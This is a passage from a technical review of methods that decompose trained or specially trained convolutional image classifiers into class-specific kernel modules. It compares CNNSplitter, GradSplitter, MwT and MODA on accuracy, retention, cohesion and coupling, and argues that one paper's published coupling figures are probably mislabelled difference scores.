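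GradSplitter also did well in a larger test on 60 networks, some of which used a third design, InceCNN, with branching layers and 3,200 kernels. Qi and colleagues trained each network on a different random sample of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, with uneven numbers of images per class. The composed models lost 0.40 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the modules kept 44% of the kernels. The loss was under one point in 55 cases and about three points at most. The original networks were weaker, however, with average accuracies of 78% to 83%.

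### Which parts of the search matter

Qi and colleagues also ran CNNSplitter with parts of its design removed. The table gives the composed model's accuracy. The first two versions still use the sensitivity test to choose starting modules.

| Network and data | No groups | Random groups | Ranked groups, random start | Complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 27.54% | 36.50% | 37.02% | 86.07% |
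| SimCNN, SVHN | 24.30% | 25.12% | 92.04% | 93.85% |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 72.71% | 84.20% | 84.32% | 85.64% |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 90.27% | 92.49% | 93.32% | 93.52% |

On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, the search needed both the ranking and the careful start. Grouping kernels at random hardly helped, so the gain came from grouping kernels with similar activation, even though activation is a poor guide to what a single kernel does. The ResCNN networks were much less affected, and on SVHN even the version without groups reached 90%. Qi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Residual connections might contribute, since they let information bypass a layer that has lost kernels it needed.

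A search can fail even when good subsets exist. In the three failures on SimCNN with CIFAR-10, the best modules appeared in generations 190 to 194, close to the limit of 200, so the searches may still have been improving. These failures are better evidence of how fast CNNSplitter finds a good subset than of how many exist.

Changing the population size or the 0.9 weight on accuracy had little effect on the accuracy or overlap of CNNSplitter's modules, but it changed how many generations the search took.

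GradSplitter keeps fewer kernels than CNNSplitter yet loses less accuracy, and Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is where the kernels are kept. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, GradSplitter keeps more kernels than CNNSplitter in the first six convolutional layers and fewer in the last seven, which fits the usual view that early layers detect general features and later layers detect class-specific ones. The second is that GradSplitter's modules do more computation, because early kernels are applied to larger feature maps that pooling has not yet shrunk. On this network, a GradSplitter module has a third fewer kernels than a CNNSplitter module but needs 168.9 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 164.3 million for the CNNSplitter module and 313.7 million for the full network.

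A third difference is that GradSplitter's modules have trained heads, which CNNSplitter's lack. Qi and colleagues did not test CNNSplitter with heads or GradSplitter without them, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing better kernels.

### Whether the subset is unique

Either program may find a set of kernels that works, but this doesn't show that the set is the only one or the best one. Redundant kernels alone can make many sets equally good. Suppose two kernels each add 2 to the "cat" score, and the module needs only one of them. Keeping either gives the same accuracy at the same size, so the choice depends on the random start. With 20 such pairs, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally good modules. A kernel outside the module may then be as useful for recognising cats as one inside it.

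For SimCNN on CIFAR-10, which had an original accuracy of 89.77%, varying the weight on GradSplitter's size penalty gives some evidence that accuracy does not uniquely determine the subset of kernels.

| Weight on size | Accuracy of composed model | Kernels kept per module |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.19% | 2,297 (54.37%) |
| 0.05 | 88.92% | 1,853 (43.87%) |
| 0.10 | 88.90% | 1,741 (41.22%) |
| 0.50 | 89.12% | 1,947 (46.09%) |
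| 1.00 | 89.66% | 4,224 (100%) |

Between the first and third rows, the modules shrink by 556 kernels while accuracy falls by only 0.29 points. The last row has the largest penalty weight, but its modules lose no kernels. Qi and colleagues explain that a large weight can remove so many kernels in one pass that accuracy collapses. GradSplitter puts accuracy first when choosing which modules to keep, so it presumably went back to a point before any removals. A weight of 0.5 also gives larger modules than 0.1. The size of a "cat module" therefore depends on the search settings as well as the class.

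The two programs also give different results on the same network. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, CNNSplitter keeps an average of 2,617 kernels per module and GradSplitter 1,741, in different proportions across the layers. The composed models differ in accuracy by 2.83 points, so the two results aren't quite equally good. Qi and colleagues do not report how many kernels the two versions of a module share. For two modules of average size, the Jaccard index could be as low as 0.03, or as high as 0.67 if GradSplitter's kernels were all among CNNSplitter's. Two random sets of these sizes would have an index of about 0.33.

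A cleaner test would be to run one program several times on the same network, changing only the random seed, which is the number that fixes the program's random choices. In GradSplitter these choices include the starting masks and heads, and in CNNSplitter they include the starting modules, crossovers and mutations. Neither paper reports such repeats, and no published study appears to have measured how far either program's masks agree across seeds. The experiment would need little computing time. GradSplitter took 67 minutes on average to split a SimCNN network trained on a sample of CIFAR-10, so ten repeats would take about 11 hours on one processor of the kind Qi and colleagues used.

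Any such comparison needs a baseline, since large sets overlap by chance. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of pruning, gives the formula. Pruning means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. If two masks each remove a share $s$ at random, their expected Jaccard index is

$$J=\frac{(1-s)^2}{2(1-s)-(1-s)^2}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

Two random masks that each keep 5% of the kernels would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.026, so even a modest overlap at that size would be informative. Class modules are much larger. Two random masks that keep 41.22% of the kernels would score about 0.26, and two that keep 61.96% would score about 0.45. The baseline should also be calculated separately for each layer, because two masks that keep nearly all the kernels in the early layers will overlap heavily there, regardless of which kernels they keep in later layers.

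Research on pruning whole networks gives some idea of what to expect, although it mostly concerns individual weights and networks that continue to train. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that two methods can reach the same accuracy at the same size while keeping different weights. It also found that the weights one method kept depended on when in training the method was used. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) compared several rules for choosing which weights to remove. With the same random seed, only about 23% of the weights kept in a small fully connected network were common to every rule, and the overlap was smaller still for a residual network. Requiring every rule to agree is a stricter test than comparing the rules two at a time.

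Similar pruning rules give similar masks. *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020) compared pruning methods on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, using CIFAR-100 and six seeds. For one rule that removes whole units, the most similar masks came from a rule that differed only in how it measured weight size. This suggests that, for class modules, agreement between two runs of GradSplitter would be weaker evidence than agreement between GradSplitter and a method based on a different principle.

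The results closest to a seed test come from work on winning tickets, small subnetworks that can match the full network when trained from their original starting weights. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) repeated the pruning from the same starting weights, with some of the other randomness held fixed. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, the tickets overlapped by less than 60% in most cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Overlap in the first layer was much higher, sometimes above 70%. The paper concludes that the tickets are not equivalent but share more than chance predicts. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, masks that started from the same weights were identical when the training data were the same. When the data differed, the masks diverged sharply, but their overlap stayed well above chance.

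If class modules behave in the same way, repeated searches would find a common core of kernels, plus others that vary from run to run. This is only a guess by analogy with the ticket experiments, in which the weights change during training. CNNSplitter and GradSplitter search a finished network, which might make their results more consistent but doesn't remove the redundancy.

Work on class-specific circuits is closer to this problem because it also selects channels for one class in a trained network. Anani and colleagues developed a method for discarding the unstable part of a selection. For each ImageNet class, they took 50 pictures, deleted each with a probability of 60%, selected channels using the remaining pictures, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a channel only if its probability of being selected was above 95%, allowing for a statistical safety margin. With these settings,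 adding, removing or swapping any one of the 50 pictures provably does not change any firm decision to include or exclude a channel.

On the residual network ResNet-101, the most accurate circuits built this way kept 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary selection. They were also more accurate on the target class, at 95% against 83%. Many of the channels in the ordinary selection were therefore unnecessary for this test. However, the test is lenient because it counts only pictures of the target class, as the sufficiency test in the FedAvg study did. The same pictures were also used to select the channels, and the full network classifies only 78% of them correctly.

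Anani and colleagues also found that their circuits were similar across random seeds. This is largely by design, because the seed affects only which pictures are deleted, and 1,000 repetitions average out most of that variation. The similarity shows that their selection rule is stable. Another rule could be equally stable but select different channels, and both sets could be enough to recognise the class.

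## How kernel subsets are scored: retention, cohesion and coupling

Two selection rules can keep different kernels for the same class, so researchers need a way to compare the results. In their 2023 paper on MwT, a method for training networks that can be separated into modules, Qi and colleagues use three measures besides accuracy. The kernel retention rate is the average share of the network's kernels that a module keeps. Cohesion is the similarity between the kernel sets used for different images of one class, and coupling is the similarity between the kernel sets of different modules. The team looks for small modules with high cohesion and low coupling. All three measures are calculated by counting kernels, without using any predictions.

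### The formulas, and an example with ten kernels

Cohesion and coupling both use the Jaccard index, $J(A,B)=|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. Suppose a network has $K$ kernels and $N$ classes. Class $i$ has $n_i$ images, image $j$ of that class uses the kernel set $S_i^j$, and the module for the class keeps the set $M_i$. Then

$$\text{Cohesion}_i=\frac{2}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_{j<k}J(S_i^j,S_i^k),\qquad \text{Coupling}_{ij}=J(M_i,M_j),\qquad \text{Retention}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{|M_i|}{K}.$$

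The published figures average cohesion over all modules and coupling over all pairs of modules.

In MwT, small extra layers learn which kernels each image needs, which gives the sets $S_i^j$. Qi and colleagues describe two ways to turn these sets into a module. The first keeps every kernel that any image of the class uses. With thousands of images, this would include many kernels that hardly any image needs, so their program instead uses a frequency threshold, keeping a kernel only if more than a given share of the class's images (0.9 by default) use it.

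Here is an invented network with ten kernels, two classes and three images per class.

| Image | Kernels it uses |
|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cat 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Cat 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| Truck 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Truck 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Truck 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Cats 1 and 2 share four of the five kernels that at least one of them uses, so their index is 0.8. Cats 1 and 3 also score 0.8. Cats 2 and 3 share four of six, which is 0.67. The average, 0.76, is the cohesion of the cat module. Trucks 1 and 2 use exactly the same kernels, and each scores 0.8 with truck 3, so the truck module's cohesion is 0.87. The average over the two modules is 0.81.

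If a module keeps every kernel that any of its images uses, the cat module holds kernels 1 to 6 and the truck module holds kernels 4 to 8. The modules keep 60% and 50% of the kernels, so retention, the average of the two, is 55%. They share kernels 4, 5 and 6 out of the eight that appear in either module, so coupling is 0.375.

With a threshold of 0.9 and only three images, a kernel must appear in all three to be kept. The cat module shrinks to kernels 1 to 4 and the truck module to kernels 4 to 7. Retention falls to 40% and coupling to 1/7, or 0.14. If we also delete the dropped kernels from each image's set, all the cat sets become identical and so do all the truck sets. Cohesion then rises to 1, so all three scores improve without any change to the network.

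### The published comparison

Qi and colleagues scored CNNSplitter and MwT on the same four tasks.

| Network and data | CNNSplitter retention | CNNSplitter cohesion | CNNSplitter coupling | MwT retention | MwT cohesion | MwT coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 61.96% | 0.9326 | 0.5277 | 11.58% | 0.8682 | 0.1372 |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 52.79% | 0.9619 | 0.6161 | 11.85% | 0.9580 | 0.1434 |
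| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 58.26% | 0.8462 | 0.5648 | 21.52% | 0.9601 | 0.2781 |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 54.03% | 0.8828 | 0.6046 | 13.37% | 0.9731 | 0.3306 |
| Average | 56.76% | 0.9059 | 0.5783 | 14.58% | 0.9399 | 0.2223 |

MwT's modules keep about a quarter as many kernels as CNNSplitter's. They also have lower coupling on every network and higher cohesion on average, though their cohesion is not higher on either SimCNN network.

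The scores for CNNSplitter and MwT are not fully comparable, because CNNSplitter works on a network already trained in the ordinary way, while MwT trains its own with a penalty for overlap between classes. On ResCNN, CNNSplitter's retention also includes the extra kernels it keeps for the residual additions. Both methods are designed to reduce overlap as they run, so a low coupling score shows that this optimization worked and is not an independent test of the modules.

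### A probable error in CNNSplitter's coupling

The coupling figures for CNNSplitter appear to be wrong, because they do not match other numbers in the same paper. In a reuse experiment, Qi and colleagues merged the modules for two classes and reported the share of kernels in the merged set. If two modules each keep a share $p$ of the kernels and together cover a share $U$, they have $2p-U$ in common, and their Jaccard index is $(2p-U)/U$. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, CNNSplitter's modules keep 61.96% each and cover 84.61% together, so they share 39.31% of the kernels. This gives a Jaccard index of 0.46, but the published coupling is 0.5277.

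The gap on that network is small enough to be noise, because the merged figure is an average over ten randomly chosen pairs of classes. The gap is too large to be noise on SimCNN with SVHN, where a coupling of 0.6161 would mean that two modules together cover about 65% of the kernels, but the reported figure is 76.04%.

The likely explanation is a mix-up between similarity and difference. CNNSplitter's search uses a difference score, which is one minus the average Jaccard index. When its developers first published CNNSplitter in 2022, they gave difference scores of 0.5277, 0.6161, 0.5648 and 0.6046 for these four networks. These are the same four numbers, to the last digit, that appear as coupling in the 2023 comparison, although its text describes them as similarities. Subtracting each from one gives values close to those that the merged modules imply:

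| Network and data | Coupling as published | One minus that figure | Coupling implied by merged modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.472 | 0.465 |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.388 |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.565 | 0.435 | 0.464 |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.381 |
| Average | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.425 |

CNNSplitter's average coupling is therefore probably about 0.42. MwT still has the lower coupling, but its advantage shrinks from 0.356 to about 0.20.

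The same check on MwT gives mixed results. The coupling calculated from its merged modules is 0.139 on SimCNN with CIFAR-10 and 0.338 on ResCNN with SVHN, close to the published 0.1372 and 0.3306. On ResCNN with CIFAR-10, the calculated coupling is 0.50, but the published figure is 0.2781. On SimCNN with SVHN, the merged modules cover 34.13% of the kernels, although two average modules would cover only 23.70% even with no overlap. Either the ten random pairs included unusually large modules or one of the figures is wrong.

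Qi and colleagues merged CNNSplitter's SVHN modules for up to ten classes, which suggests that the SVHN networks have ten modules, not five, and so recognise all ten digits.

*MwT-artifact* (2024), a public 11.5-gigabyte download, contains the trained models, modules and logs behind the comparison, so anyone with a suitable computer could answer the coupling question.

### How much overlap chance produces

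Small modules tend to have low coupling scores even when their kernels are chosen at random. If two modules each keep a random share $p$ of the kernels, the chance baseline from the previous section becomes $p/(2-p)$. This is about 0.40 at CNNSplitter's average retention of 56.76% and about 0.08 at MwT's 14.58%. Both baselines are calculated here from the published retention rates. Qi and colleagues do not compare their scores with a chance level.

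If CNNSplitter's coupling is really 0.42, its modules overlap about as much as random sets of the same size. On each of the four networks, the corrected coupling is only 0.023 to 0.025 above chance. A search that rewards difference between modules and flips a tenth of its choices at random in every generation might produce this result. The kernels themselves may still not be a random choice, because the composed models classify well and random subsets of this size might not.

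The average coupling between MwT's modules is 0.22, nearly three times the level expected by chance, and on ResCNN with SVHN it is more than four times that level. So MwT scores better on coupling because its modules are small, even though they overlap a lot for their size. Some of this overlap is probably useful, since every class may need the same early kernels for edges and colours.

The formula assumes that modules keep the same share of kernels in every layer, and uneven retention raises the overlap expected by chance. VGG16 has 1,152 kernels in its first seven convolutional layers and 3,072 in its last six. MwT's modules for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 keep 17.28% of the kernels, for which the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.09, and their published coupling is 0.1751. If each module instead kept a random 40% of the kernels in the first seven layers and 8.8% in the last six, overall retention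 would be the same, but the expected overlap would be about 0.17. Uneven retention could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between 0.09 and the published coupling.

### What a high cohesion score requires

A network that uses every kernel on every image has a cohesion of 1, because any two images use identical sets. Its coupling is also 1 and its retention is 100%, so its cohesion is not evidence that its kernels are class-specific. Ordinary networks come close to this, and cohesion was high throughout the ordinary training of the VGG16 network described earlier.

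Qi and colleagues have a good reason to reward cohesion during training. When they removed that reward, cohesion fell quickly as coupling fell. Low cohesion makes modules large, because if each cat image uses a small but different set of kernels, the cat module has to include all of those sets.

The two methods' cohesion scores are hard to compare because the methods define a used kernel differently. CNNSplitter counts a kernel as used if its feature map contains any nonzero value. If every image activated a random 95% of a module's kernels, the formula for random sets would give a cohesion of $0.95/1.05$, or about 0.905, which is close to CNNSplitter's average of 0.9059. This average may show only that most kernels respond to most images, and truck images might score as well as cat images in the cat module. Measuring the cat module's cohesion on images of other classes would test this, but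 the published results do not include that comparison.

MwT's 90% threshold alone guarantees that a module's cohesion is above 0.8. A module keeps only kernels that more than 90% of the class's images use, so an image misses fewer than 10% of them on average. Two images therefore miss fewer than 20% between them on average, and share more than 80%. MwT's published cohesion scores at this threshold, from 0.8682 to 0.9758, all fall in the narrow range between 0.8 and 1.

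This argument assumes that the program deletes a module's dropped kernels from the image sets before it calculates cohesion, as in the ten-kernel example. The cohesion formula does not include the threshold, but the published cohesion changes with it, so the program must perform some step like this. Qi and colleagues say they skip this step when they track the scores during training.

They measured the effect of the threshold on one trained ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10. The last column is again arithmetic from the retention rate.

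| Threshold | Retention | Cohesion | Coupling | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.36% | 0.8572 | 0.3594 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 24.74% | 0.9437 | 0.2412 | 0.14 |

Raising the threshold improves all three scores without further training. The modules lose a third of their kernels, and coupling falls as they shrink. The overlap does not improve relative to chance, going from 1.6 times the random level at the lower threshold to 1.7 times at the higher one.

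Qi and colleagues also tested merged modules, apparently for sets of three classes. When the merged modules went from 72.57% of the kernels to 50.51%, accuracy on those classes fell only from 97.77% to 97.23%. Kernels that appear in only some images of a class therefore seem to matter little for this task. But the researchers also gave each merged model a new output layer and trained the whole model for a few more passes, which may have made up for the missing kernels.

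### Separate sets are not the same as separate functions

The scores compare sets of kernels, so they measure how far a method has separated the classes, not whether the modules work. If the cat and truck modules swapped kernels, retention and coupling would stay the same, but neither module could be expected to recognise its class. Ten random subsets that each keep 14.58% of the kernels would score about 0.08 on coupling, much better than MwT, but nobody would expect them to classify images well.

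In 2020, Pan and Rajan found that most of the composed models performed barely better than guessing with the method that had the least overlap.

Two modules can also depend on each other without sharing any kernels. In the full network, a kernel that belongs only to the cat module may receive input from kernels that belong only to the truck module. Coupling measured by shared kernels would be zero, but deleting the truck kernels would change what the cat kernel computes. Software engineers used "coupling" to mean such connections, which a count of shared kernels leaves out.

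Low overlap is not always desirable either. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) also uses the Jaccard index, calculated over the connections that modules keep, but treats a high value as an advantage because the model built by recombining the modules is smaller. Two modules that each keep a share $p$ of the network and have a Jaccard index $J$ together cover $2p/(1+J)$ of it. If each keeps 20%, the pair covers 40% of the network when they share nothing and about 27% when $J$ is 0.5. MwT's merged modules for two classes keep 25.79% of the kernels on average, against 79.62% for CNNSplitter's, because each MwT module is small. At the same module size, more overlap would make the merged modules smaller still.

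Overlap is a drawback when people want to repair one class without disturbing the others, because editing a shared kernel affects every module that contains it. So whether a coupling of 0.2 is better than 0.4 depends on how the modules will be used.

Qi and colleagues say their paper is the first to define cohesion and coupling for neural networks, and that evaluating them "remains an open problem". They chose the Jaccard index partly because earlier work had used it to compare modules, but they say other measures of overlap might serve as well.

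### Measures proposed since

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 score modularity in other ways, though not all of them study image classifiers.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which is about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), measures connections. For a group of units $C$, it adds up the absolute values of the weights inside the group, $W_{\text{int}}$, and of the weights that cross its boundary in either direction, $W_{\text{ext}}$. The isolation of the group is

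$$I(C)=\frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}}}.$$

If the internal weights add up to 6 and the crossing weights to 2, isolation is 0.75. Isolation is closer to what software engineers meant by coupling, and it would detect the cat kernel that takes input from truck kernels. But it also depends on size, and a group that contains the whole network always scores 1. If the weights are spread evenly and a group holds a random share $p$ of every layer, the expected isolation is $p^2/(p^2+2p(1-p))$, which simplifies to $p/(2-p)$. Coupling has the same chance level, but high isolation counts as good and high coupling counts as bad, so isolation favours large modules while coupling favours small ones.

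*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* uses networks that activate one block of units per layer for each image. It scores them by mutual information, which here measures how much the choice of block tells us about the image's class. For ten equally common classes and ten blocks, the score would be about 3.3 bits if each class always used its own block, and zero if every class used the same one. A network that treats all images alike therefore gets the lowest possible score, although its cohesion would be perfect. The paper reports this score together with accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Unselected blocks are off during testing, so the accuracy depends on the selected ones. However, the method needs a network that picks a single block, so it doesn't suit CNNSplitter and MwT, whose modules share kernels.

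Lee and colleagues ask for low overlap in addition to matching predictions, because ten full copies of a network would match its predictions perfectly.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) includes function in its definition of modularity. Its tests on recurrent networks divide the network's internal state into two parts, one for each of two functions, and set one part to zero at every step while the network runs. The division counts as functionally modular only if removing each part damages its own function and spares the other, a result known as a double dissociation. For kernels, this would mean that removing the cat module's kernels ruins accuracy on cats but not on trucks, and removing the truck module's kernels does the reverse.

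For pretrained vision networks, the paper uses a different test that removes nothing from the network. For a given image, the test finds the closest images in each part of the network's state and counts how many share a particular property with it, such as content or style. This shows which information each part holds, but not whether the network uses it.

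## Networks trained to separate their classes

Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it does not push a network to use separate kernels for cats and trucks. Several research groups have added penalties for sharing kernels between classes to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Comparing the resulting networks with ordinary ones shows how far training can separate the classes' kernels and how much this reduces accuracy.

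### MwT: a mask for every image

MwT (modularizing while training) attaches a fully connected layer, the mask generator, to each convolutional layer. The generator takes the same input as the convolutional layer, after average pooling has reduced each channel to one number, and outputs one number per kernel. Tanh and ReLU bring these numbers into the range from 0 to just under 1. The network multiplies each feature map by its kernel's number, so a kernel with 0 contributes nothing for that image and a kernel with 0.4 contributes at 40% strength. For 3-by-3 kernels, the generator has one weight for every nine in its convolutional layer.

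Qi and colleagues train the network and the generators together from random starting weights. They could not put the Jaccard index into the loss because, like GradSplitter's on-off masks, it changes in jumps. They use the cosine similarity between masks instead. It is 0 if two images use no kernels in common and 1 if their masks have the same proportions. Write $m_i^j$ for the mask of image $j$ in class $i$, $n_i$ for the number of images of class $i$ in the current batch, and $N$ for the number of classes. The cohesion and coupling losses are

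$$L_{\text{ch}}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{2}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(m_i^j,m_i^k),$$

$$L_{\text{cp}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{h<i}\frac{1}{n_h n_i}\sum_{j,k}\cos(m_h^j,m_i^k),$$

and training minimises

$$O=L_{\text{ce}}+\alpha L_{\text{ch}}+\beta L_{\text{cp}},$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy.

Suppose a network has four kernels, two cat images have the masks (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and two truck images both have (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The cat masks have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and the truck masks of 1, so the cohesion loss is 0.02. The cat masks overlap with the truck masks in the second kernel, with similarities of 0.36 and 0.48, so the coupling loss is 0.42. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1.5$, the cohesion term adds 0.01 to the total loss and the coupling term adds 0.63, so training would mostly push the second kernel out of one class's masks.

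The cosine similarity between two classes' masks can fall without any kernel leaving either class's set. For example, the masks (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) use the same two kernels, so their Jaccard index is 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22. A network can therefore reduce its coupling loss considerably while its classes still share every kernel. Only a similarity of exactly zero guarantees that the sets are separate.

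Without the cohesion loss, the network could lower its coupling by switching on only a few kernels per image, and different ones even for images of the same class. As the previous section described, cohesion then drops and modules can grow. This growth can occur if a module keeps every kernel that any of its images uses, but with a frequency cut-off, the module would instead lose kernels that many of its images need.

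After training, the program applies the 0.9 frequency threshold from the previous section, counting a kernel as used if its mask number is above zero. It then discards the generators, so a kernel that always contributed at 40% strength now contributes at full strength. As a result, even the retained kernels no longer produce the values the later layers were trained on, which may be one reason the modules need further training before reuse.

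### What the separation cost

Qi and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 for 200 passes through the data, with and without the extra losses. They set the two loss weights separately for each network and data set.

| Network and data | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Ordinary accuracy | MwT accuracy | Kernels kept per module | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 92.29% | 90.86% | 17.28% | 0.1751 |
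| VGG16, SVHN | 1.0 | 2.0 | 95.84% | 94.74% | 14.15% | 0.2246 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 93.39% | 91.59% | 24.74% | 0.2412 |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 1.3 | 1.5 | 95.84% | 95.95% | 25.89% | 0.3115 |
| Average | | | 94.34% | 93.29% | 20.52% | 0.2381 |

The average loss in accuracy is about one percentage point. Ordinary networks make few mistakes on CIFAR-10, so even a small drop there can be a large relative increase in errors. ResNet18 made 27% more errors with MwT than without it. These accuracies are for the whole trained network with its mask generators running, so they measure how the training affects accuracy, not how good the modules are. Training with MwT also took about twice as long on the networks that Qi and colleagues timed, 107 minutes against 53.

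For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed little as $\alpha$ varied from 0.5 to 0.9 or $\beta$ from 1.2 to 2.0. Raising $\beta$ made images of the same class use less similar kernels, and setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 made accuracy more erratic during training.

Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, a rival group, later repeated the experiment in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, running the published MwT code five times on each of the same four tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.40 points, from 94.49% to 93.09%, which is close to the original result.

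Ngo and colleagues also tested MwT on harder tasks, where it did much worse. On CIFAR-100, VGG16's accuracy fell from 69.46% to 62.48% and ResNet18's from 72.82% to 60.02%. MobileNet, a smaller design in which many kernels process only one input channel, fell from 89.42% to 53.55% even on CIFAR-10. On two 100-class subsets of ImageNet, MobileNet averaged 23.51% and 19.77% over three runs, with standard deviations of 39 and 33 points. Standard deviations that large are possible only if two of the three runs on each subset stayed at about 1%, the accuracy of random guessing, while the third reached about 69% on one subset and 57% on the other. They used MwT's default settings, so a better choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ might have raised accuracy in some of these runs.

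### A table that assigns kernels to classes

Three years before MwT, *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tied kernels to classes directly by adding a gate after the last convolutional layer. The gate is a table $G$ with a row for each class, a column for each kernel, and entries from 0 to 1. For an image of a cat, the program multiplies each feature map by its entry in the "cat" row, so the network has to recognise the cat using mainly the kernels assigned to cats. The program learns the table together with the network's weights.

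At first, they wanted each kernel to belong to exactly one class. They relaxed this because similar classes share features and because gradient descent cannot handle all-or-nothing entries. In the version they used, each column's largest entry must be 1, so every kernel belongs fully to at least one class, and a penalty applies if the table's entries add up to more than a limit $g$. The loss is

$$L=\text{CE}(y,\tilde y)+\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\tilde y^{G})+\lambda_2\,d(\lVert G\rVert_1,g).$$

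Here CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the true class, $\tilde y$ is the network's ordinary prediction and $\tilde y^{G}$ is its prediction with the gate in place. The last term penalizes the table's total, $\lVert G\rVert_1$.

The gated prediction is flawed as evidence because the program uses the correct label to choose the row. A network could learn to answer "cat" whenever only the cat kernels are on, while making little use of the image itself. The ungated path removes that clue, and Liang and colleagues use it alone for testing. They also found that minimising all the terms at once worked poorly, since the gate blocks most kernels and leaves only a weak signal for training. They therefore alternate between training with and without the gate. On CIFAR-10, one pass in three through the data uses the gate and updates the table.

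ResNet20 is a small residual network with 64 kernels in its last convolutional layer. Across 20 copies, each class typically had about six of these kernels to itself, and classes shared the remaining four or so. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 reached 91.92% accuracy with gated training and 91.69% with ordinary training, a difference of 23 test images. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, gated training lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 69.76% to 67.84%.

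To measure class-specificity, Liang and colleagues average each kernel's feature map into one number and calculate the mutual information between that number and whether the image belongs to a given class. They take the highest value over all classes for each kernel, then average over the kernels:

$$\text{MIS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_{c}\,\text{MI}(a_k;\,\mathbf 1_{y=c}),$$

where $a_k$ is kernel $k$'s average activation and $\mathbf 1_{y=c}$ is 1 for images of class $c$ and 0 otherwise.

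On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.1119 with ordinary training to 0.1603 with the gate. With ten equally common classes, a kernel that identified its class perfectly would score 0.325 (using natural logarithms), so the ordinary kernels reached about a third of the maximum and the gated ones about half.

The ImageNet scores, 0.5514 and 0.6259, are harder to interpret. If the images came evenly from all 1,000 classes, each class would be so rare that even a perfect kernel would score only 0.008. Liang and colleagues may have sampled the images differently, or their estimate may be inaccurate, so the CIFAR-10 scores are safer evidence.

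Because the gate acts only on the last convolutional layer and the classes still share the earlier layers, it produces class-specific kernels but not a complete module from image to answer. In Liang and colleagues' removal test, the network needed these kernels to recognize their classes.

### MODA: training the activations directly

MODA, the method Ngo and colleagues propose, applies its losses to the network's own activations, without masks or a gate. In convolutional layers, it averages each feature map to get one number per kernel. Fully connected layers already have one number per unit, so MODA can separate them too, which MwT does not attempt.

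Two of MODA's three losses resemble MwT's. One rewards similar activations for images of the same class, and the other penalises similar activations for images of different classes. Both measure similarity by cosine. The third, compactness, sums the activations and pushes small ones towards zero. It addresses cases like the masks (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which have a low cosine similarity although both kernels remain in use. MODA adds the three losses to the cross-entropy with weights of 1, 1 and 0.3. Each class's module then keeps the units that were active for at least 90% of that class's training images.

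Ngo and colleagues compared ordinary training, MwT and MODA on the same networks. In the table, "ImageNet-100R" means 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Module size and overlap are shares of the whole network's weights, with size averaged over modules and overlap over pairs of modules. The last column gives an approximate Jaccard index, $o/(2s-o)$, where $s$ is size and $o$ is overlap.

| Network and data | Ordinary accuracy | MwT accuracy | MODA accuracy | MODA module size | MODA overlap | Implied Jaccard index |
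|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 90.55% | 91.86% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 69.46% | 62.48% | 70.11% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet-100R | 85.11% | 71.41% | 85.63% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.78 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.37% | 91.04% | 90.94% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 72.82% | 60.02% | 70.79% | 22.7% | 14.6% | 0.47 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet-100R | 85.57% | 77.45% | 85.25% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 0.98 |
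| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.42% | 53.55% | 89.34% | 8.9% | 4.4% | 0.33 |
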